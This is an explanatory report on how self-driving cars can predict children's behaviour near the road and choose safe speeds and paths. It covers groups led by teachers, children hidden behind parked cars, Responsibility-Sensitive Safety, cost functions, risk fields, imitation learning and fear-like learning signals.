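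The teacher makes sudden runs less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose her presence cuts each child's chance of running out from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. With ten children, the chance that at least one runs out is then about one in 500, twice that for a single unaccompanied child. One child's run may also set off another. Rasouli and Tsotsos describe research in which pedestrians were more likely to break the law after seeing someone else do so, and other research in which people in larger groups were less likely to imitate others. Neither finding was specifically about children. They also report that groups tend to pay less attention to traffic and cross in shorter gaps, so the car should not treat all ten children as aware of it because one is.

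Prediction methods differ in how well they can represent a line of children following a teacher. A reachable set computed separately for each child ignores the teacher's influence. This is safe, because the set allows for the child running whatever the teacher does, but it cannot predict that the whole class is about to follow her. *VLM-VPI* uses the movement record of only one pedestrian, so the rest of the line can affect the prediction only through a written description of the picture. Many trajectory models take account of neighbours but do not distinguish companions from strangers.

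Newer models distinguish a pedestrian's companions from other people nearby. *Who Walks With You Matters* (Zou, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this by how far apart people have been over time, using the same threshold for everyone. Its successor, described in *Socialality Anchors* (Zou, Wong and colleagues, 2026), learns a separate rule for each pedestrian from both distance and speed, and includes a short forecast of where people are heading. Both papers report more accurate predictions on standard tests. The successor can also treat a teacher as a child's companion without treating the child as the teacher's, so the child's predicted path can depend more on the teacher's than hers does on the child's.

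This comes closer to a teacher and her class, but distance and speed do not identify who is in charge. A child running to catch up moves much faster than the rest of the line, so the model might classify the child as outside the group, even though the child is running because they belong to it. A model can also use neighbours' past movements and still forecast each person's future separately. For the teacher and her class, a developer needs joint forecasts, each describing what the whole group does, such as "everyone waits", "everyone crosses" and "everyone crosses but the last two, who then run".

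### How children react to a slowing car

The car's behaviour also changes what children do. *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (Devi Subramanian, O'Neal and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results of the Iowa experiment with a driverless car and a green light, which included adults as well as children. Sometimes the car stopped for them, either gradually or abruptly. For one group, a light on its roof changed from red to green early, while the car was still approaching. For another it changed late, and a third group saw no signal.

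Both adults and children waited longer when the car braked abruptly. With gradual braking and an early green light, both stepped out well before the car had stopped. The late light made children wait until the car had stopped. Without any signal, children crossed in front of the moving car, much as they did with the early light, but adults did not. The researchers call this a "concerning overreliance on gradual vehicle deceleration".

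Adults seem to want more evidence than children before crossing. The University of Leeds' *Making self-driving cars human-friendly* describes a model in which pedestrians add up clues from a car's distance, speed, braking and headlights until they have enough to decide, and often wait until the car has almost stopped. In terms of this model, children either need less evidence or give more weight to braking. But older participants can also misread a slowing car. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, participants crossed in 54% to 57% of the trials in which a driverless car slowed for traffic lights and not for them, whether or not the car displayed a signal.

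Slowing down early could therefore encourage a child to step into the road. Ābele and colleagues suggested that drivers might maintain their speed for this reason, and the Iowa results make the concern more credible. Maintaining speed is still a poor solution, because some children will run out whatever the car does. Braking late and hard might keep more of them on the kerb, but the car would be travelling fast when it is closest to them.

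It would be better to finish slowing early. Under the example requirement, the car brakes gently to 10 mph by the time it is ten metres from the teacher, then holds that speed, so children nearby see little braking that they could mistake for an invitation to cross. If someone near her steps out while the car is still slowing, it has room to stop. For instance, at 20 metres from her it is doing about 17 mph and needs about eight metres to stop. The Iowa cars that slowed did so to stop, so a developer would still have to test how children respond to a car that slows and then drives past.

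If the car is giving way, it should stop completely, well short of the line, before showing any green light. The University of Iowa researchers recommend the same timing. Children entered the road 1.5 seconds sooner when the light came on early, and a car braking gently to a halt is still doing nearly 7 mph 1.5 seconds before it stops. Even a correctly timed light shows only that this car has stopped, and the oncoming lane may still be unsafe.

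The prediction software should also forecast the children's behaviour separately for each manoeuvre the planner is evaluating, because a child who would wait for a car travelling at a steady speed may step out in front of one that is slowing. Recordings of ordinary traffic will contain few examples of this, since human drivers rarely slow for waiting children.

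## Choosing a speed when a child may be hidden

Prediction software works only on people the car has detected, so it cannot help with a child completely hidden behind a parked van. The planner therefore has to choose a speed that allows for somebody who may not be there.

### Why quick reactions are not enough

Suppose a car passes a row of parked cars, leaving a gap of width w between them and its path. A child runs out from between two of the parked cars at speed u (in the earlier formula, u was an impact speed) and comes into view at their outer edge. The child reaches the car's path w/u seconds later.

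As in the earlier example, a child who appears close enough to the car can run only into its side. Here that means less than v·w/u metres ahead, if the car holds its speed. If the child appears farther ahead than that, the car has to stop. The hardest case is a child exactly v·w/u metres ahead, because a child any farther away leaves more room to brake. The car can always stop in time only if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·w/u

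Dividing by v and rearranging gives the speed limit:

v ≤ 2a(w/u − t)

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) builds a more detailed model on the same two conditions: whether the person can get in front of the car and, if so, whether the car can stop in time.

The table below assumes a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, slightly higher than the 7 used earlier. The computer's delay is 0.3 seconds and the human driver's is one second. The child runs at 3 metres per second and the adult walks at 1.4. "None" means that no speed guarantees a stop.

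| Side clearance | Computer, running child | Computer, walking adult | Human, running child | Human, walking adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 mph | 15 mph | None | None |
| 1.5 m | 7 mph | 28 mph | None | 3 mph |
| 2 m | 13 mph | 40 mph | None | 15 mph |
| 3 m | 25 mph | 66 mph | None | 41 mph |

With two metres of clearance, a self-driving car can pass a hidden person at 40 mph if that person is a walking adult, but at only 13 mph if the person is a running child. With one metre, the car can barely move if the person is a running child. A human driver cannot guarantee to stop for the child even with three metres, so drivers on streets lined with parked cars rely on children not to run out.

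Even with no delay, a self-driving car passing a gap that a child might run out from could go no faster than 24 mph with two metres of clearance, or 12 mph with one metre.

Extra side clearance raises the speed limit more than one might expect. For a running child, each extra ten centimetres raises it by 1.2 mph. Moving over by half a metre therefore raises it by 6 mph, even though the car gains only a sixth of a second. Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier work showing that keeping as far away as possible is the most important precaution around obstacles that block the view. However, between two rows of parked cars five metres apart, a car two metres wide can keep at most 1.5 metres from each row, which limits it to 7 mph.

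The formula assumes that the child was already running while hidden behind the parked cars. If the child started from a standstill at the edge of the cars, with the acceleration assumed earlier, the limit with two metres of clearance would be 31 mph instead of 13 mph.

It also assumes that the car detects the child at once. If the detector needs another 0.2 seconds to recognise a half-visible child, the limit falls by 7 mph. A car with better detection can therefore drive faster at the same level of safety, but a developer who overestimates the detector will set the speed too high.

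### Planning for people the car cannot see

To apply a limit like this, a planner first has to work out where somebody could be hiding. It can trace lines from the sensors to the edges of each obstacle and mark everything behind it as unseen. It then places an imaginary pedestrian at the point in the unseen area closest to the car's path and chooses a speed as if that person were about to run.

Set-based verification can account for many possible hidden people at once. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, treat each critical edge of the car's view as a potentially hidden obstacle. Their method assumes a range of positions and speeds for the obstacle and computes everywhere it could go, which is called its reachable set. A planned path passes the check only if it stays clear of that set. A path that passes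 is guaranteed to avoid hidden road users only if they stay within the assumed ranges.

A planner can shrink these sets by using earlier observations. If the sensors showed that a gap between two parked cars was empty one second ago, a child running at 3 metres per second can be no more than 3 metres into it now. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) combines this kind of tracking with contingency planning, in which the car prepares one continuation of its manoeuvre for driving on if nobody appears and others for stopping if somebody does. The car need not brake yet, as long as it keeps enough room to stop if someone appears. Because the planner also takes into account how much more the sensors will see a moment later, the car can drive less cautiously than it could if the planner assumed the view would never improve.

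The guarantee does not cover a child who runs out in front of a car, because Nyberg and colleagues aim to avoid hidden road users who are "rule-compliant". Their model also concentrates on hidden vehicles and assumes that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight. The same method could cover a running child if the developer added illegal entries into the road to the set, but this would make the set much larger.

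Probabilistic methods instead estimate how likely it is that somebody is there. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) considers a crossing hidden by stopped vehicles and assumes that pedestrians arrive at random, at a fixed average rate λ. The chance that at least one arrives during a dangerous interval of τ seconds is then 1 − e^(−λτ), or roughly λτ when the risk is small. A developer could set λ separately for each street and hour, with a high value outside a school when classes end and a low one at midnight. Children run into the road too rarely for a fleet to estimate λ for each street by counting those events, so the estimate would probably depend on how many children its cars detect on the pavement.

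According to *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021), set-based methods can guarantee safety but may make a car drive so cautiously that it disrupts traffic, while probabilistic methods handle uncertainty better but don't guarantee safety. With either approach, the developer has to decide how fast the hidden person might move.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known attempt to write down what a car may assume about other road users. RSS defines a safe distance for each kind of encounter and a proper response, usually braking, for when the distance becomes unsafe. Under RSS, anyone who fails to make that response is responsible for the resulting collision. A car that obeys RSS should never cause a collision, though it may still be involved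 in one.

When the view is blocked, RSS requires the car to plan for the worst case, except for situations it classes as unreasonable, such as a hidden road user moving faster than a set limit. This limit depends on the place and on who has priority, and the paper does not give it a value. The limit is u in the formula above. With two metres of clearance, the car may pass at 40 mph if u is 1.4 metres per second, but at only 13 mph if u is 3.

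Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a self-driving car can assume a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car "will not perform a cut-in", meaning that they will not step into its path. This amounts to setting u to zero, which removes the limit on the car's speed. Under the Austrian draft's principle, a car could assume this of an adult but not of a child.

*Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, by Mobileye, the driver-assistance company behind RSS, explains why the model does not assume that a hidden child is running. In its example, a child runs at 10 km/h from behind a parked car, and the camera first sees the child when the car is 0.3 metres short of the child's path. The paper concludes that the car would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second, even if it passed five metres from the parked cars, and calls this "too defensive".

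That conclusion comes from a rule much stricter than is needed to avoid a collision. The child needs 1.8 seconds to cover five metres, and with the braking and delay assumed above, the formula gives a maximum passing speed of more than 50 mph. Mobileye gets less than 1 metre per second because it requires the car to be able to stop before the child's path, even if the car would be well past before the child arrived. It requires this because it puts the child's stopping distance at about 15 metres, which is more than the width of most residential roads. But the values it gives for the child's delay, acceleration and braking produce a distance of about five metres, and the Austrian children in the earlier tests stopped within two metres on average. Assuming a hidden child requires very low speeds where the car passes close to the child's possible hiding place, but not where it passes five metres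 away.

Mobileye offers a rule for assigning blame instead of a speed limit based on the child. A car that hits a pedestrian who was hidden is not responsible if it braked after the pedestrian became visible, without accelerating first, and if its average speed from that moment until the collision was lower than the pedestrian's. If a car met the first condition and averaged 2.9 metres per second, a child who ran into it at 3 metres per second would therefore be at fault.

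Under this rule, the faster the child runs, the faster the car may travel without being to blame, even though a faster child gives it less time to stop. Graubohm and colleagues also point out that the condition on average speed could itself require the car to drive at less than 10 km/h near parked cars, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that such speeds are too defensive. Above all, blame is the wrong basis for choosing a speed around a six-year-old. A developer may need to know who is legally responsible, but a planner built only to avoid responsibility could treat some collisions with children as acceptable.

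### What the simulations and road tests show

In simulation, planners that allow for hidden people can be safer than ordinary planners and quicker than the most cautious ones. Wang, Jia and colleagues tested one in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025), at a junction where a parked truck hid pedestrians who were about to cross. They first simulated many runs from different positions and speeds to estimate the chance of passing safely from each. During the drive, the planner adjusts the car's speed to keep that chance above a chosen level.

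In one set of tests, cars started 120 metres away at 6 metres per second, and the planner's target was a 95% chance of safety. Each method had 50 trials.

| Method | Trials without a collision | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' planner | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Braking whenever there is any hidden risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stopping at the junction | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Planning for the worst case within a short horizon | 90% | 29.2 s |
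| A network trained to imitate an expert | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Holding a constant speed | 74% | 9.3 s |

With 50 trials, the difference between 98% and 96% is a single collision, so the top three methods are about equally safe on this evidence. The evidence that the new planner saves time is stronger. It saved even more in another test, taking 27 seconds while the planner that braked for any risk took 55. But a 95% chance of safety would be far too low on a real street. The simulated pedestrians came out about every six seconds, so the 5% risk is less alarming than it sounds, but 50 trials could not confirm the very low risk that a real car would need.

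The simulated pedestrians also walked at only 1 metre per second, and similar studies assume similar speeds. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) assumes that a pedestrian hidden between parked cars moves at no more than 0.84 metres per second. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2021) draws pedestrians' speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.6, so fewer than one in a hundred would move as fast as 3 metres per second. The next table applies the formula to these speeds, with the computer's delay and braking.

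| Assumed speed of the hidden person | Limit with 1 m clearance | Limit with 2 m clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 m/s (*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*) | 32 mph | 74 mph |
| 1.0 m/s (Wang and colleagues) | 25 mph | 61 mph |
| 1.5 m/s (average in Koç and colleagues) | 13 mph | 37 mph |
| 1.6 m/s (Graubohm and colleagues) | 12 mph | 34 mph |
| 3.0 m/s (running child) | 1 mph | 13 mph |

A planner can therefore perform well in these simulations and still drive much too fast for a child. Before relying on a published collision rate, a developer should check how fast the hidden pedestrians were moving.

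In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) further trained networks that turn camera images and a navigation instruction directly into a path for the car. They took street scenes reconstructed from nuScenes recordings and added a parked vehicle and an adult or child who emerged from behind it. The training examples came from a rule-based expert, which slowed before reaching the parked vehicle whether or not anyone was behind it. After each round of training, the researchers generated more examples of the situations in which the networks still failed.

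After five rounds, the better network's plans were collision-free in 76.5% of test scenes, up from 39%. The other network's share rose from 26.1% to 57.9%. In matching scenes with no pedestrian, the networks braked unnecessarily at most 1.3% of the time. When Luo and colleagues left such scenes out of the training, the collision-free share reached 94.4%, but only because the network braked indiscriminately.

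Both networks learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, but improved little at braking once the pedestrian had appeared. Early slowing is the more valuable skill near children, though a network that still planned a collision in nearly a quarter of scenes is far from ready for the road. The scenes could also have been harder. The pedestrian always came into view at least 1.1 seconds before the car would have reached them, whereas a child running across two metres allows only 0.67 seconds. A car with the computer's delay and braking could stop from 25 mph in every scene.

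The same researchers tried the better network in a full-size car. The car passed safely in four of five runs after the network's extra training, compared with one of five before. This is encouraging because the network had no further training on real roads. With so few runs, though, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

Other recent results apply less directly to children. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner tested in simulation and on real roads at junctions with blocked views. In simulation, it finished up to 30% sooner than the methods it was compared with. But it assumes that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, which the paper says limits its use around pedestrians, who don't follow lanes. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tests more childlike behaviour, with simulated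 pedestrians who turn back, hesitate or appear suddenly, and reports that its planner had no collisions in some settings.

### Would the traffic stop?

A planner that assumed a running child behind every parked car would drive many residential streets at little more than walking pace. Graubohm and colleagues simulated the delay in a deliberately difficult case, with a car passing three large motorhomes with 32.5 centimetres of clearance. At a steady 30 km/h, the car took 16.8 seconds. When it allowed for a hidden person walking at 1.6 metres per second, it took 29.1 seconds and slowed uncomfortably, almost to a stop, at each motorhome. Under extreme assumptions, including a sprinting pedestrian and black ice, it took 76 seconds.

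Too much caution can stop a car from finishing its manoeuvre. In a simulation in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018), a car whose planner ignored hidden people narrowly missed a pedestrian. A cautious planner slowed the car to about 2 metres per second, which shortened the distance it planned ahead so much that it could not find a way round the vehicle blocking the car's view.

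One way to choose a speed is to weigh the chance that a child runs out against the delay from slowing down. Suppose a car drives at 25 mph past 100 metres of parked cars, with two metres of clearance and 17 gaps where a child could emerge. At each gap, the front of the car would hit a child who ran out within a particular period of about a third of a second. If a child runs out of each gap once a year on average, the car hits a child about once in 5.6 million trips. Slowing to 13 mph would prevent these collisions and add eight seconds to each trip, which is roughly 500 days of total delay for each child spared. Outside a school at home time, if children ran out 100 times as often, the delay for each child spared would be about five days.

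The impacts would be at up to 17 mph. The Highway Code gives a figure of one death in 20 at 20 mph, so most of the children would probably survive. Each death prevented would then mean 28 years or more of delay on the ordinary street and about 100 days outside the school. Slowing is clearly worthwhile near the school. On the ordinary street, reasonable people could disagree, especially if other cars are waiting behind. But the once-a-year figure is a guess, and Graubohm and colleagues note that nobody can quantify this risk without knowing how often pedestrians emerge from hidden places.

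A designer could also apply the earlier idea of a tolerated impact speed to this limit. If V is the limit from the formula and c is the tolerated impact speed, the new limit is

v = (V + √(V² + 4c²))/2

With two metres of clearance, accepting an impact at 5 mph raises the limit from 13 mph to 15 mph, and accepting one at 10 mph raises it to 18.5 mph. With one metre, the limit rises from 1 mph to 5.6 mph or 10.6 mph, so nearly all of the permitted speed depends on accepting that the car may hit the child. European rules instead require a self-driving car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden place, according to Graubohm and colleagues. A car travelling at 50 km/h could meet this requirement and still hit a child at 30 km/h.

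Better sensor positions reduce the delay without adding risk. When the obstacle is a tall motorhome, sensors at the front corners of the car see into a gap sooner than sensors on the roof or behind the windscreen. When it is a small parked car, a roof sensor may see over the bonnet. Cities could also remove parking spaces where children cross. Graubohm and colleagues argue that the public should decide how much of any remaining risk is acceptable, because developers are not competent to make that choice.

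Weighing by probability gives no reason to drive faster past the teacher and her class, because the children in view are strong evidence that there are more behind the parked car. The planner should assume they are there. The example requirement lets the car pass at 10 mph with 1.5 metres of clearance, while the formula allows only 7 mph. The quicker response and harder braking assumed here shorten the stretch in which the front of the car could hit a running child to about 35 centimetres, with impacts at up to 5 mph. To eliminate that stretch, the developer would have to lower the cap to 7 mph or require about 1.75 metres of clearance.

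## Building caution into the choice of speed and path

The formula for a hidden child sets a maximum speed, but the planner also has to account for traffic behind the car, oncoming cyclists and the people in view. Developers can turn these estimates of danger into a speed and a path in several ways. In some, an engineer sets the level of caution, and in others the software learns it from human drivers.

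### Fixed rules

The simplest method is a rule, such as driving at no more than 10 mph and leaving at least 1.5 metres of space whenever a child is near the kerb. The planner discards every manoeuvre that breaks the rule, whatever it predicts the child will do, and picks the best of the rest. The evidence for rules is limited but encouraging. In the *VLM-VPI* simulations, a rule to brake earlier for children more than halved the cars' close encounters with them.

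Rules work badly near their thresholds. If the speed cap covers only children within 2 metres of the kerb, the car passes a child standing 2.1 metres back at full speed, then has to brake if the child shuffles forward. A developer can let the cap rise gradually with distance, but then has to justify the speed chosen at every distance. Rules also conflict with each other, and a dozen rules make 66 pairs that might. On a narrow street, for example, a car may not have room to leave 1.5 metres beside both the children and an oncoming cyclist, so somebody has to decide in advance whether it passes slowly with less room or waits.

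### Weighing risk against delay

A cost function handles such conflicts by putting everything on one scale. In its simplest form, the score of a manoeuvre is

J = p₁·H₁ + p₂·H₂ + … + c·T

where p is the probability of hitting a particular person, H is the harm the collision would do, T is the delay and c is the cost of each second of delay.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that planners usually treat risk as potential harm to the self-driving car itself, and proposes one that can instead assess risk from the viewpoint of any other road user. A 20-kilogram child poses little danger to the people in a car, so a planner that counted only harm to those people would have almost no reason to slow down for the child.

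*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) gives a detailed public example of a planner that considers the risk to every road user. The planner generates many possible paths and calculates each person's risk on each one. Harm is a number between 0 and 1, based on American crash records, that depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change the person's speed. The planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless it has no alternative. It then scores the remaining paths on comfort, progress and risk. The risk score combines the average risk, how unequally the risk is shared, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

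In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared this planner with one that protected only its own car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner, while those to the car were similar. But the total harm to people outside the car in the simulated accidents was about the same with both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of accidents.

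The planner would underestimate the risk near children because it predicts each pedestrian's position as a bell curve around the single most likely path. A child standing at the kerb will most likely stay there, so the curve is centred on the kerb. If its standard deviation one second ahead is 30 centimetres and the car's path is 1.5 metres from the child, the child would have to move five standard deviations to reach it. The bell curve gives that a probability of about one in 3.5 million, whereas the earlier example assumed that a child runs out in one encounter in 500. With a probability that small, the expected harm is close to zero for any reasonable estimate of how bad a collision would be.

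The other problem is that averaging risk across all road users can understate the danger to a child. If a child is the only one of ten road users in danger, the average is a tenth of the child's risk, and with twenty road users it is a twentieth. A busy pavement could therefore make the planner less careful with each child. The score for the worst possible harm doesn't shrink in this way, so giving it more weight would help.

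In *Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also give more weight to risks faced by vulnerable people. According to a press release from HKUST, the Hong Kong university that led the work, the system would treat a child walking near the road as high risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, it cut potential harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other high-risk road users by 51.7% and completed its journeys 13.9% faster. The 51.7% figure is for potential harm rather than actual collisions, and the release gives no separate result for children.

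### One decision worked through

Suppose the car is about to pass the teacher's line and can either hold 25 mph or slow to 15 mph for 60 metres. The stretch takes 5.4 seconds at 25 mph and 8.9 seconds at 15 mph, so slowing adds about 3.6 seconds. Braking gently before and accelerating gently after would add nearly another second.

The benefit of slowing down, on the other hand, depends on the chance that somebody runs out in such a way that the car would hit them at 25 mph but not at 15. The earlier guess for a lone child was one in 100,000. The earlier examples also assumed that adults run out a twentieth as often, so the chance for an adult is one in two million. For the teacher and her class, the chance is again twice that for a lone child, or one in 50,000.

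The designer also has to decide how much delay counts as being as bad as one such collision. Suppose the figure is 10,000 hours of one person's time, whoever the victim is. If one collision in 20 is fatal, that amounts to about 23 years of delay for each death prevented, with no extra allowance for injuries. All these numbers are illustrative.

| At the kerb | Chance of a collision that slowing would prevent | Expected harm avoided, in seconds of delay |
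|---|---|---|
| One adult | 1 in 2,000,000 | 18 |
| One child alone | 1 in 100,000 | 360 |
| The teacher and ten children | 1 in 50,000 | 720 |

If the car has one occupant and nobody is behind it, slowing is worth the 3.6-second delay in every case, including for the adult. If five more cars are following, each with one occupant, the total delay is about 22 seconds, and slowing is still well worth it for the child but no longer for the adult.

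The result for the child is also less sensitive to bad guesses. If the probabilities are ten times too high, the harm avoided falls to 1.8 seconds for the adult and 36 seconds for the child, so the car should slow only for the child. On a street with no other cars, slowing for the child would stop being worthwhile only if the child's probability were 100 times too high.

The same method can help choose between 15 mph and 10 mph. With 1.5 metres of clearance and a half-second delay, the period during which a running child would meet the front of the car lasts 0.80 seconds at 25 mph, 0.48 at 15 and 0.32 at 10. Slowing from 15 to 10 therefore prevents about half as many collisions as slowing from 25 to 15, and adds another 4.5 seconds to the trip. Even if these slower collisions are only a quarter as bad, avoiding the harm is worth a delay of 45 seconds for a lone child but only about two seconds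 for an adult. On these numbers, the car should pass the child at 10 mph or less and the adult at 15.

### Risk fields

A risk field replaces the list of possible collisions with a map. In the usual version, each object and road edge has a zone of danger around it that fades with distance, and the car looks for a path that avoids the worst of it. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, attach the field to the driver instead. It covers the places where the driver believes the car might soon be. Along the car's predicted path, its height at a distance s is

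p·(s − v·T)²

where v is the car's speed, T is how many seconds the driver looks ahead, and p is a constant that sets how steeply the field rises towards the car. The field stops at s = v·T. The model multiplies the field by the danger of whatever occupies each spot, and adds up the results to get the perceived risk. It does not try to make this risk as small as possible. It drives at the speed it wants until the risk passes a threshold, then slows or steers to bring it back down.

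With a three-second look-ahead, the field extends about 34 metres at 25 mph and 20 metres at 15 mph. A child 20 metres ahead is well inside the field at 25 mph but at its edge at 15 mph, so slowing down reduces the perceived risk. Moving over also reduces it, because the field also fades to either side.

Kolekar and colleagues set the model's parameters from one 25-year-old man driving in a simulator, then compared its behaviour with published studies of seven situations, which included bends, parked cars and oncoming traffic but not pedestrians. The model reproduced the main trends, such as moving away from cars parked along one side and slowing down when cars were parked on both sides.

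A developer could make this model careful around children by assigning a high danger to the places they occupy. But the field responds only to physical objects in view, so the model would treat an empty gap between two parked vans as safer than the vans. Kolekar and colleagues acknowledge that the model would also speed up at a junction, because the road is more open there, when a human driver would slow down. They suggest adding artificial danger to places such as junctions and zebra crossings, and a developer could do the same for gaps where a child might be hidden.

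Fitting the field to human drivers can also build their misjudgements of risk into it. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that, compared with objective measures, drivers systematically overestimate the risk from vehicles on a collision course and underestimate it from vehicles in the next lane. If they also underestimate the risk from children on the pavement, the fitted field will set that risk too low. *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields* (2022) found that its own risk field predicted drivers' acceleration and braking less accurately, which is a serious weakness when the aim is to slow down.

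### Copying drivers

In imitation learning, a developer trains a network on recordings of human drivers until it does what they did, so no one has to define danger explicitly. Many end-to-end systems, which go straight from camera images to a path, learn at least partly this way.

A network trained on drivers like those in Auckland would copy their failure to slow for children. If a few of those drivers slowed a lot and the rest not at all, a network trained to match the average would slow by about 3 km/h, while one trained to match the most common behaviour would not slow at all. Neither would copy the careful drivers, and training on more recordings of the same traffic would not change that.

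The developer can instead give the network a more careful driver to copy, as Luo and colleagues did with their rule-based expert. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hands control to an expert when it estimates that a situation is too dangerous, then learns from what the expert does. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained network. With either method, the car learns to be careful around children only if the expert is careful around them.

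Language models could give a car a reason to slow down near children. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes an early study that showed street scenes to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, and asked it questions such as whether a pedestrian was crossing in front of the car. The model gave plausible answers, but if a class of schoolchildren was waiting to cross, a correct "no" would give the car's planner no reason to slow down. *VLM-VPI* tries to recognise children, but its extra caution comes from a braking distance that an engineer chose.

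### Learning signals modelled on fear

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, with rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones. Collisions are rare, so a car that learns only from them learns little about what to avoid. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) tried to address this by adding a signal from the human body. When people are startled or anxious, less blood flows to their fingers and the pulse measured there weakens, sometimes before anything has gone wrong.

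Four people drove a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes each, with a pulse sensor on one finger. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view, and used its prediction as part of the reward:

reward = λ × (task reward) + (1 − λ) × (predicted calm)

The task reward was for driving fast or reaching a goal, for example. When the two parts were suitably balanced, the software learned faster than with either part alone, and collided less often while learning.

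The experiment does not show that a car trained this way would slow down for children. The maze contained no people, and the software controlled only the steering. The signal also can't be better than the driver's own reaction. Chirles and colleagues found that hazard films barely raised young drivers' skin responses above those for routine driving, so a network trained on responses like theirs might respond little to a line of children. *Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning* (2025) instead uses brain activity recorded while people responded to street photographs. It focused on pedestrians crossing and cyclists changing lanes, not on children waiting.

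Later systems calculate "fear" without measuring anybody's body. Hu and colleagues define it as

F = β × (predicted danger) + (1 − β) × (uncertainty)

where β sets the balance between the two. When F passes a threshold, the expert takes over. A second signal, called curiosity, measures how far the system's last prediction missed, and lowers the threshold when the surroundings are unfamiliar. According to the paper's abstract, the system committed fewer safety violations in tests that included hidden hazards.

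Near the teacher's line, though, curiosity could make the car less cautious. Children standing still are easy to predict, so the system's curiosity would be low and its threshold high. It would then tolerate more estimated danger beside them than beside something strange but harmless. The method also limits fear only on average during training, and two dangerous seconds outside a school hardly change the average for an hour's drive.

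Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, criticise an earlier fear-based system for tying fear to the current situation instead of to what the car is about to do. Their system predicts the next few moments, estimates the danger, and chooses between a normal driving policy and an emergency one. They tested it at simulated junctions with other vehicles but no pedestrians. In the medium-difficulty scene, it avoided a collision in 97.6% of runs, which is still far too low a rate for real streets, and took 22.3 seconds on average. The normal policy alone avoided one in 97.3% of runs but took 29.8 seconds. Removing the fear penalty from that policy reduced its success rate to 93.6%. The penalty therefore seems to prevent collisions, while switching between policies mainly saves time.

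### Whether the car needs a feeling

The argument for giving a car something like a feeling is that fear helps good drivers. Fear starts before the danger is certain and doesn't depend on a list of known hazards. A nervous driver slows down, looks harder at the gap between the parked cars and moves a foot to the brake, all at once. A rule that only capped the speed would leave out the other two responses. McDuff and Kapoor argue that bodily responses are useful for learning because they warn of danger even when no accident follows, as is the case in most encounters with children.

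But software can produce all of these effects without feeling anything. It can use an estimate of danger to lower the speed, make the detector examine the gap more closely and prepare the brakes. If preparing the brakes cuts the response delay by 0.2 seconds, a car at 15 mph stops 1.3 metres sooner. Kolekar and colleagues' model drives in a recognisably human way using only a risk score and a threshold. Rong and colleagues name two of their signals after brain chemicals, norepinephrine for nervousness and serotonin for calm, but train each to follow a simple formula based on estimated danger. When the value of one formula rises, the other falls by the same amount, so the second signal adds little information.

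The evidence favours the second answer, at least for the narrow question of how to drive. None of these experiments needed a system that felt anything, and the Auckland drivers' feelings evidently did not make them slow down much. Developers can still usefully copy fear's range of effects. A single warning signal that changes speed, attention and readiness together could be better than three separate rules, provided that children at the kerb set it off.

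### Extra care and the value of a life

The harm in the worked decision was the same for a child and an adult, and only the probability differed. This matters because a rule from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) forbids any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge was asked whether a car that must hit either a child or an older person should choose between them. He answered that it should not decide on the basis of age.

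Under another of the commission's rules, cars should drive in a "defensive and anticipatory manner" and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Slowing down for the teacher's line falls under this rule, because a collision can still be avoided. The car slows because children are more likely to run out, not because their lives are worth more. If it would slow equally for an adult who was just as likely to run out, such as someone drunk or confused, then it is using age only as a clue to behaviour.

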